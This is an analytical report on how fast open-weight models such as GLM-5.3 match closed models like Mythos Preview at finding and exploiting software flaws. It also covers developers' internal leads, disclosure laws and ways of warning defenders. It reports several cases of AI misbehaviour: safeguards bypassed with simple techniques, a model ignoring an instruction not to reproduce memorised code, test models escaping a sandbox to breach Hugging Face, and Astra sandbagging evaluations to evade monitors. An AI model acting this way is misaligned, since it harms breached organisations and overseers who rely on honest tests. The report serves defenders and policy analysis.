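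Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, made his prediction in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). His company was trying to build the model he predicted, which is unusual for a forecaster. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy security chief. If his seven to ten months run from the day he spoke, his window is January to April 2027.

Past lags also give forecasts that don't depend on anyone's judgement. In October 2025, Epoch AI published an average lag of 3.5 months for general ability, which gives a forecast of 22 July 2026. AISI's figure of six to ten months, for the cyber abilities of open models released in 2025, gives a range from 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027. Both forecasts assume that open models take no longer to match an unusually large jump than an ordinary one.

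Dropping that assumption gives a much later date. Suppose a closed model is *a* months ahead of the trend. Closed models in general would reach its level after *a* months, and open models following the same trend at their usual lag, L, would get there after *a* + L. With Epoch AI's estimate of seven months for *a* and AISI's July estimate of four to seven months for L:

*a* + L = 7 + 4 = 11 months at the low end

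*a* + L = 7 + 7 = 14 months at the high end

On this reasoning, open models would have matched Mythos Preview in exploit-building between March and June 2027. They would have taken that long only if they had kept improving at a steady pace while closed models jumped ahead.

### How Z.ai built GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Both are built on the same base model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so all of the improvement came from more post-training.

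*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai trained the model using reinforcement learning on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, many of which resembled long software projects. In one task, the model had to work out why a training system had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the results were still as good. Z.ai's developers couldn't build enough of these tasks by hand, so AI agents built many of them and some of the scoring rules. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

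Z.ai included practice in finding security flaws when it trained the open model GLM-5.3, and the model got better at finding them. It improved even more at building exploits, which Z.ai hadn't planned. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Lambert's rough guess of eight trillion for a model like Mythos Preview. By the same arithmetic that gave 100 chips for an eight-trillion-parameter model, GLM-5.3 would need about ten chips and cost around $1,000 a day to run. If size had been the main obstacle to matching Mythos Preview at building exploits, a model this small should not have come close.

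For the first two weeks, only selected security partners could test the model, in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai's added protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, called the delay the first of its kind by a Chinese developer.

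Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 were weak. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a rival product, but in independent tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

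### Finding flaws

Z.ai's headline result was on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (Axios identifies the Anthropic model in this comparison as Fable 5.) On this benchmark, an open model matched Anthropic's best model within 80 days of the Anthropic model's launch.

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is limited evidence of parity. The benchmark contains 1,507 past flaws, and the lead amounts to about ten of them. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest possible score, in which case a tie is little evidence of which is better. CyberGym also gives the model a description of each flaw and requires it to write code that triggers a crash, whereas someone searching for unknown flaws has no description to start from.

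Memory may inflate scores as well. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code, according to Pogorelec. A model that remembers the original only has to spot the difference. In a separate test, Irregular forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so it isn't clear that memory helps open models more. But the finding is a reason to doubt that high scores on known code will carry over to new code.

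Some people believed that open models had caught up even earlier. In June, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in a headline that GLM-5.2 had just matched Mythos at finding bugs, 70 days after Mythos Preview's announcement. On 26 June, Tom Uren argued in Lawfare that advances in open models had made the debate over Mythos irrelevant. AISI and CAISI found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Opus 4.6, the February model, so it hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview in cyber skills overall. It may still have matched it at finding bugs if, as Epoch AI suspects, Mythos Preview had little advantage there.

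Open models seem to have reached parity in finding flaws by 28 August at the latest, and possibly well before. Nobody can give a more exact date without a harder test.

### Building exploits

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far below the 78.0% that Z.ai measured for Mythos 5 and the 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The result is much closer against Mythos Preview. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview in July, less than three points above GLM-5.3. The two scores come from different testers, but Z.ai's figures for other models agree well with official ones. Z.ai measured 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, while UK AISI and CAISI measured 32% and 24%. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be noise, so GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview 4.7 months after its announcement.

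Mythos Preview's score of 57.2% may be too low, though. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview, yet Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Perhaps CAISI gave Mythos Preview less time or weaker tools, or tested the early version. If the April version would really score around 70%, GLM-5.3 was still well short of it, and the clearest test of exploit-building ended in a defeat for GLM-5.3 rather than a near-tie.

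Several groups have tested GLM-5.3 since its release. On 17 September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open model, according to Fasano and colleagues. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute, in an evaluation published on 30 October, rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at building exploits. These results support Z.ai's claim of a large improvement, but neither shows that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview.

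Epoch AI tested a more practical skill, the ability to turn published security fixes into working exploits. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the fix appears in the public code before most users receive the update, and anyone who reads it can work out what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Each exploit would need only one click from the victim. The April warnings were about this kind of ability, whether or not GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

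Anthropic treats the forecast as fulfilled. Fasano and colleagues recall the company's aim of giving defenders a head start before attackers had "similarly capable models", and write that such models "have now arrived". They say GLM-5.3 resembles Mythos Preview in being strong at building exploits, which is a looser standard than an equal score. Anthropic has mixed incentives in saying this. It benefits if people see open models as dangerous, but it also has to concede that the head start it gave defenders lasted less than five months.

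### Whole attacks

GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In those three, it used its initial access to reach internal services, got around blocked connections, and coordinated work on several machines. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

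The published scores for Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 use different rules, but they can be compared roughly. Mythos Preview's 29.2% is the share of all its runs that succeeded. Irregular counted a scenario as complete for GLM-5.3 if it succeeded in any run. Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded every single time in its three scenarios, its share of successful runs could not be higher than:

3 ÷ 13 = 23%

If both models faced the same scenarios, GLM-5.3 was behind Mythos Preview on whole attacks. The gap may have been small, or GLM-5.3 may have succeeded only once in dozens of runs.

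### Epoch AI's cyber index

A combined index should be harder to distort than any single test. In October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on its cyber index, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. (This was before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.)

Epoch AI's summary could mean six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release or before 16 October, when Epoch AI published the figure. Counting back from the release gives late January to late February, before Mythos Preview, which would mean GLM-5.3 had not caught up with it. Counting back from publication gives mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes 7 April, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up. The second reading fits the other evidence better, because AISI had already found GLM-5.2 level with the best closed models of February on single skills, and GLM-5.3 is clearly stronger than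 GLM-5.2.

### When the clock starts

Even if everyone agreed that GLM-5.3 was a match, they could still disagree about how long it took:

| Start of the clock | Time until 28 August |
|---|---|
| Mythos finishes training, mid-February (estimated) | 6.4 months |
| News of Mythos leaks, about 24 March | 5.2 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | 4.7 months |
| Anthropic launches Mythos 5, 9 June | 2.6 months |

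According to Platformer, the leak happened because Anthropic had misconfigured the system that runs its website, which made a draft post about the model public. The draft already warned of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, so the leak gave anyone who took it seriously two more weeks' notice.

The last row doesn't give the lag for exploit-building, because GLM-5.3 was far worse at it than Mythos 5. The 28 August date shows only that the lag behind Mythos 5 in that skill is longer than 2.6 months.

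### Who was right

Stamos's forecast was good. If CyberGym is a fair test of finding bugs, open models caught up at least 40 days before his date of 7 October, and "something like six months" is loose enough to include that. But his error was in the more harmful direction, because a security team that had planned to finish on 7 October would have lost more than a fifth of its time.

Whether Lambert's forecast was right depends on the starting date. GLM-5.3 arrived too early for his range if measured from the announcement, but about two weeks inside it if measured from mid-February, which is closer to what he wrote. However, a range a year wide is hard to miss and of little use for planning. The same answer applies to his narrower question about a lag of six to nine months, where measuring from February gives a more useful result.

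Clinton's forecast allowed too much time if GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview. If a match has to build exploits as well as Mythos 5 does, GLM-5.3 doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, and its window is still open in December.

Tang's prediction has come true for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on a general index. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, the same as Fable 5 in June, but GLM-5.2's score rose from 51 to 53 between those dates, so the two scores of 60 may not be comparable. A model can also count as a "rival" while scoring somewhat lower. On Z.ai's own coding test, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of the tasks and Fable 5 completed 39.5%.

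The simple average of past general lags gave a date of 22 July, which was 37 days too early. Its error was about as large as Stamos's, but in the safer direction. Adding extra time for the size of the jump gave a date of March 2027 at the earliest, which was much less accurate if GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 didn't match it, the longer forecast could still be right about exploit-building.

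### How much one case can show

A forecasting method that is right half the time will pass a single test half the time. Suppose that a good method gets within two months of the truth in 90% of cases and a poor one in 40%. (These figures are invented.) Someone who starts out undecided between the two and sees one success should now think it 69% likely that the method is good:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) = 69%

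This is a modest gain in confidence. The gain is smaller if people can choose the test, the target model and the starting date after seeing the result, because a poor forecast then has several chances to look right.

The forecasts and the outcome may also not have been independent. Every other developer learned from Anthropic's announcement that a model could do this. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access, according to Baptista and Chen, and it deliberately trained the model to find flaws. Without the announcement, Z.ai might have put its effort elsewhere and the lag might have been longer.

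GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploit-building score within two months, and in independent testing by Artificial Analysis it came within a few points of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index. This one case is enough to refute the claim that Pukar Hamal, the founder of SecurityPal AI, made to Axios in June, that China lacked the chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. It also shows that open models can make sudden jumps in hacking ability, a possibility AISI had left open in July. It can't show how often such jumps will happen, and it isn't evidence about models' abilities in biology.

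Future forecasts would be easier to judge if they named the model version, the test, the score and the deadline. One example would have been "By 7 October 2026, an open model will score at least 57% on ExploitBench." Going by GLM-5.3 alone, that forecast would have missed by 2.6 points. With a threshold of 50%, it would have come true 40 days early.

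## What unreleased models hide

Published lags between closed and open models are almost always counted from the day the closed model became publicly available. *How far behind are open models?*, for example, counts from 12 September 2024 for OpenAI's o1-preview. But the developer had the capability before release, sometimes many months before. This internal lead makes published lags harder to interpret, and it can give defenders extra warning or none at all, depending on who hears about the capability while the model is still private.

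### What a hidden lead does to the forecast

Suppose that a developer first has a capability in month 0 and an open model matches it in month 9. Here are three things the developer could do in between (the numbers are invented, in months):

| What the developer does | Internal lead (I) | Release lag (L) | Sharing delay (S) | Warning time (I + L − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model and the finding in month 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
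| Tells defenders privately in month 1, releases in month 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Tells nobody until it releases the model in month 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Open models arrive in month 9 in every case. Defenders who hear in month 1 therefore get eight months of warning, whether or not the public hears too. If the developer tells nobody before releasing its model in month 5, defenders get only four. An analyst who knows only the release dates would see a lag of eight months after a quick release and four months in both cases where the developer waits. Open models would seem to catch up twice as fast when the developer waits, even though their arrival date is the same.

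A published lag therefore equals the warning time only when S equals I, which means that defenders learn of the capability on the same day as everyone else. Anyone who hears earlier has longer than the published lag suggests. (The example ignores distillation, which a later release would also delay.)

Changes in how long closed developers hold models before release can also create a false trend. If developers began waiting three months instead of one, and open models still caught up nine months after the closed models were finished, the published lag would fall from eight months to six. If closed developers began releasing sooner, open models would seem to be falling further behind.

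Even the date when the public learns of a capability can be ambiguous. OpenAI announced its o3 model and some test results on 20 December 2024 but released the model on 16 April 2025. In the scores behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, the first open model to score above o3 was Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026. That was 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after its announcement. OpenAI changed o3 between announcement and release, so the true lag for the released version may lie between those two figures.

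### How long developers keep models to themselves

Developers rarely publish the date when a model first showed a capability, so analysts have to use other dates, such as the end of training, the start of internal use or the first test by outsiders.

The longest well-documented delay is still GPT-4's 218 days. In *How useful is the information you get*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when its forerunner, Q*, already existed. Q* was probably weaker than the finished o1, so the lead for o1's full abilities may have been shorter.

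Cloutier and colleagues' figure of 114 days for Mythos rests on an assumed date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives a firmer one, 24 February, when a first early version became available to staff after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. That was 42 days before the announcement and 105 days before Fable 5. Since this was an early version, training may well have continued beyond mid-February.

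Outside testing also gives a minimum for the internal lead, because a developer can't hand over a model it doesn't have. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected such dates from developers' and testers' reports, with an AI model doing much of the research. Combined with release dates, they give:

| Model | Earliest known date inside the developer | Release or announcement | Delay |
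|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ends, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 218 days |
| GPT-5 | METR receives a first version, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI begins testing, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use begins, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | At least 42 days |
| GPT-5.5 | The nonprofit SecureBio begins testing, 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 21 days |

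The recent delays look much shorter than GPT-4's, but they are only minimums. Buck and Anders do think that delays have shrunk, because competition pushes developers to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. Delays also shorten the time developers have to earn back the cost of training before rivals catch up. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the policy writer Dean Ball explains that developers earn back much of that cost in the first few months after release.

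Release delays could grow again. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from the summer of 2026, estimates that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Its author expects delays to lengthen mostly because governments will have more say over releases, but also because stronger models need more checks. Buck and Anders suggest that delays could also grow if a developer used its own models to pull far ahead of its rivals, since it would then be under less pressure to release them.

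Some models may never be released. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what developers would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that developers would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them, partly so that rivals couldn't distil the originals. Outsiders would then measure how long open models take to catch up from the release of the weaker model, without knowing how far ahead the original was.

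Adding the internal leads to the published lags gives a different history of how quickly open models catch up:

| Closed model | Internal lead | Release lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 months | About 14 months, to DeepSeek-V2 | About 21 months |
| o1-preview | Up to 10 months | 4.3 months, to DeepSeek R1 | Up to 14 months |
| Mythos Preview | At least 1.4 months | 4.7 months, to GLM-5.3 | At least 6 months |

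Open models took slightly longer to match Mythos Preview than o1-preview when counting from each model's release, but they may have taken less than half as long when the time before release is included. Three cases measured with different tests can't establish a trend, and GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. Still, the cases support Cloutier and colleagues' view that longer safety testing doesn't explain why open models seem to catch up faster. If internal leads have shrunk, published lags understate how much faster open models now catch up.

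### OpenAI's warning about Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI publicly warned of a dangerous capability in a model it had not yet released. In July, models OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it by being able to do either of two things:

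- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal

OpenAI had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

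OpenAI paused only part of its training. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed the July incident, so the Astra finding was at most part of the reason.

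OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and published the model's first results. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test on which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. OpenAI worried that material from the test might have reached Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra gained full code execution on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, using fewer tokens, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

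OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice, but reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for vetted users. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the first testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's published scores describe the version for vetted users, so an open model that matched them would make those abilities available to everyone.

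### What a defender could learn from the notice

OpenAI shared information about Astra in stages, each with its own delay. Defenders learned Astra's possible category within a day of OpenAI's decision, and the first results 25 days after that. OpenAI published the full system card when it released Astra two days later.

The 7 August notice gave defenders a date and a definition but no scores. It didn't reveal which kinds of software Astra could break into, how often it succeeded, how much each attempt cost or how it compared with open models. The phrase "cannot rule out" could describe a model that barely met the definition, far exceeded it or didn't meet it at all.

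A hospital's head of security could still use such a notice as a reason to ask for money, hire staff or install updates faster, all of which help against almost any attacker. But the notice did not help in deciding which systems to fix first. The results of 1 September were a little more useful for that, since they named browsers and operating systems.

The notice also gave defenders an earlier start. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that lag applies to Astra, an open model will match it between early March and early April 2027. Defenders who started work on the day of the notice have 27 more days, or about 13% to 15% more time, than those who waited for the release. Astra may be an unusually large jump, in which case open models could take longer than average to match it.

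OpenAI had good reasons to hold some details back. It had tested Astra for only a few days, and describing unfixed flaws would have helped attackers. But a benchmark score doesn't reveal new flaws. Even a provisional ExploitBench result would have let defenders compare Astra with Kimi K3, whose 32% was then the highest published score for an open model.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in warning about dangerous hackers. Forlini reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and such a warning is good advertising for a product that keeps hackers out. The later results support the warning, but the commercial interest is a reason for developers to publish results along with the category, so that outsiders can judge for themselves.

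### When developers misjudge their own models

A developer can only warn about capabilities it has noticed. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the July incident showed that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

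Time lost this way counts towards the sharing delay, even if the developer hides nothing. In the invented example where defenders hear in month 1, suppose the developer's testers don't notice the capability until month 3. The most warning anyone can then get is six months instead of eight.

Internal models may be especially easy to misjudge. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing them, notes that it is unclear whether developers test internal models as systematically as the ones they release. Without such testing, developers are more likely to discover problems only after something has gone wrong.

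A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught. The evidence comes largely from tests with that instruction, so it doesn't show that Astra would do this unprompted. Even so, a low score from a very capable model is now weaker evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

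Developers can overestimate their models too. Leaked answers may have contributed to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, as OpenAI suspected. Underestimates are worse for early warning, though, because they leave defenders with none, while overestimates lead them to prepare too soon.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

Laws that cover internal models mostly address the dangers a model poses while it is still inside the company, such as theft, misuse by employees, or the model acting against its developer's wishes. Lawmakers didn't write them to warn hospitals or software makers about what open models will soon be able to do.

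California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess the risk of a catastrophe from internal use of their models. The law's definition of catastrophe covers certain incidents, including some AI-driven cyberattacks, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must send a summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law, so ordinary defenders would not see them.

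A model can also go from internal use to release between two reports. If reports come every 91 days and their timing has nothing to do with the model's, the chance that a reporting date falls within Mythos Preview's 42 days of private use is:

42 ÷ 91 = 46%

There is a 30% chance that a report falls in the 27 days between the Astra notice and Astra's release. A lead as long as GPT-4's 218 days would always include at least two reports, so the reporting duty works best for models that stay private for a long time.

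New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the act, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. The paper proposes a single report that would satisfy all three. Developers would write a new one whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to write a report on Mythos Preview in February, regardless of its quarterly reporting dates.

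Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further in one respect by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could check a developer's account of its own models, which matters when the only other evidence is the developer's word. But a yearly audit is too slow to give warning of a model that stays unreleased for only six weeks.

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates models that developers put on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes models that developers use internally before release, as they seem to have done with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, from models that never leave the company. The Act's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, covers the internal use of models that are later released. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes how they have used the model, for example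 to develop or evaluate other models. The report is tied to the model's release, so it arrives when the internal lead is nearly over.

The Act is less clear about models that are never released. Recital 97, part of the law's explanatory introduction, exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

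Neither SB 53 nor the code specifies which facts about internal models a developer must disclose or make public, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* A developer could submit a summary on time without including any test scores.

### Government testing before release

Governments learn more when they test models themselves. In August 2024, the American institute now called CAISI signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before and after release. UK AISI also tests unreleased models with developers' consent.

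The tests usually start late. According to miclchen, UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch and had eight days with Opus 4.5 but only three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI had about a week with each Opus model. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

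Even short tests can improve a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers found several ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, and that the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters. But a test that starts a week before launch gives a government only a week's warning. Other defenders get no warning unless the government shares the findings, which it may have agreed to keep confidential.

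In August 2026, the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release. Axios reported that companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would carry it out or what would count as a serious enough national risk. A longer review would lengthen the internal lead, which would give defenders more time if the reviewers shared their findings with them. If the findings stayed secret, defenders would still have to wait for the release, and would then have less time before an open model caught up.

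### Proposals for reporting internal capabilities

Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer a standard set of questions about their internal models. The most useful question for defenders is how an internal model's abilities differ from those of the developer's public models, including any sudden jump in hacking ability. Developers would also disclose the share of computing power that goes to internal models, and would report scores on two benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, at every major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

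The two benchmarks would give little early warning of misuse. They measure AI research and programming, because the proposal is mainly about models that help to build other models. For the same system to warn of cyberattacks or biological weapons, developers would have to add tests of the relevant skills.

Developers object that such reports would give away secrets. A rival could learn about a new model long before its release, or infer a company's priorities from its computing figures, and speed up its own work. Details of safeguards could help attackers get around them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that foreign adversaries already have reason to steal internal models, and announcing a powerful one would tell them when to try.

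Charnock and colleagues answer most of these objections by proposing that the public get short summaries, in some cases after a delay, while regulators and trusted auditors get the details in confidence. They point out that developers already publish some of this information. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview without offering the model for general use.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that if the best internal models are far ahead of the public ones, society is less able to understand what AI can do and react in time. It favors releasing models sooner. But releasing a model with a dangerous capability sooner would also give attackers earlier access to it, whereas a report on the capability could warn defenders without giving anyone the model.

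Giving some information only to regulators and auditors is a reasonable way to keep it from rivals and thieves, but it makes early warning harder. The restricted information would include the details a hospital or a browser maker could act on, such as which kinds of software a model can break into. Someone at the regulator or auditor would have to decide what to pass on, and to whom, within the few weeks before the model comes out.

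## Whether findings reach defenders in time to use them

A finding protects people only after someone uses it to repair a system. For a software flaw, the model's developer must first tell the people who can fix it, or give defenders access to the model so they can search for flaws themselves. Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix and get users to install it. In 2026, AI models found possible flaws far faster than people could complete these steps.

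Finding, reporting and repairing a flaw can be quick. Anthropic's staff first had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the OpenBSD project published a fix for the 27-year-old flaw on 25 March. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the fix in the project's public code. The whole process therefore took at most 29 days, and Anthropic announced the model 13 days later. Anyone who installed the fix promptly had removed the flaw five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. This is close to a best case, though, because OpenBSD's developers specialise in security and Anthropic chose the flaw as a showcase.

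### Four ways to warn defenders

A developer that discovers a dangerous hacking capability in its own model can pass on the warning in four ways:

| Channel | Who receives it | What they can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Everyone, including attackers | Ask for money and staff, install updates sooner | Too vague to show which systems to fix |
| Private report to a software maintainer | The people who can repair the flaw | Write a fix | Covers one flaw at a time |
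| Government briefing | Officials | Test the model, warn operators, ask for a limited release | Other defenders may never hear |
| Trusted access | Vetted organisations | Search their own systems with the model | Leaves out everyone else |

Public notices can be vague, as OpenAI's first one about Astra was, and they can also come too late. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, but CAISI, a US government body, didn't complete its assessment until 8 July. By then, anyone could have been using the model for 22 days.

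Private reports are much more precise. They go to the people who maintain a program's code and often include a suggested fix. For example, after GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes, and Mozilla has begun distributing updates, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). But a maintainer who receives such a report doesn't learn what else the model can break into.

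Government briefings have mainly affected who gets access to a model. OpenAI briefed US officials on GPT-5.6 Sol before announcing it on 26 June. At their request, it limited the preview to a small group of vetted partners and gave the government the partners' names, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. OpenAI also gave CAISI and UK AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing.

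Trusted access is the only one of the four that lets defenders find problems nobody has told them about, including mistakes in how an organisation has set up its own systems, which no software maker can fix from outside. Such mistakes matter in real attacks. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July after escaping an isolated test environment. According to Brockman, the models combined previously unknown flaws with passwords and other credentials leaked online.

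### Who gets the models

Anthropic began Project Glasswing with a small group of mostly large organisations. About 50 partners had access to Mythos Preview in early April (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Starting with big software makers is sensible, because a fix that Microsoft makes to Windows protects every customer who installs it.

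In early June, Anthropic widened the project, and Infosecurity Magazine put the number of additional organisations at 150. The warning time before GLM-5.3 therefore depended on who the defender was:

| Defender | What they received | When | Time until 28 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD's developers | A report of one flaw | By 25 March | At least 156 days |
| First Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview | 7 April | 143 days |
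| Organisations added in June | Mythos Preview | About 5 June | About 84 days |
| Everyone else | The public announcement | 7 April | 143 days, but with no access to the model |

OpenAI chose to admit more people and check who they were. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, all of whom would have to verify their identity. That month OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests than the ordinary model. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May and GPT-5.6-Cyber in August.

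OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August. Members of Daybreak Blue can use general models to find flaws, study malicious software, respond to attacks and check fixes, with some safeguards still on. Daybreak Red is for more advanced defence and offensive work, such as attacking a client's network with permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Even trusted users may have to wait for the newest abilities. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI blocked it from building exploits and promised Daybreak members more advanced uses later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

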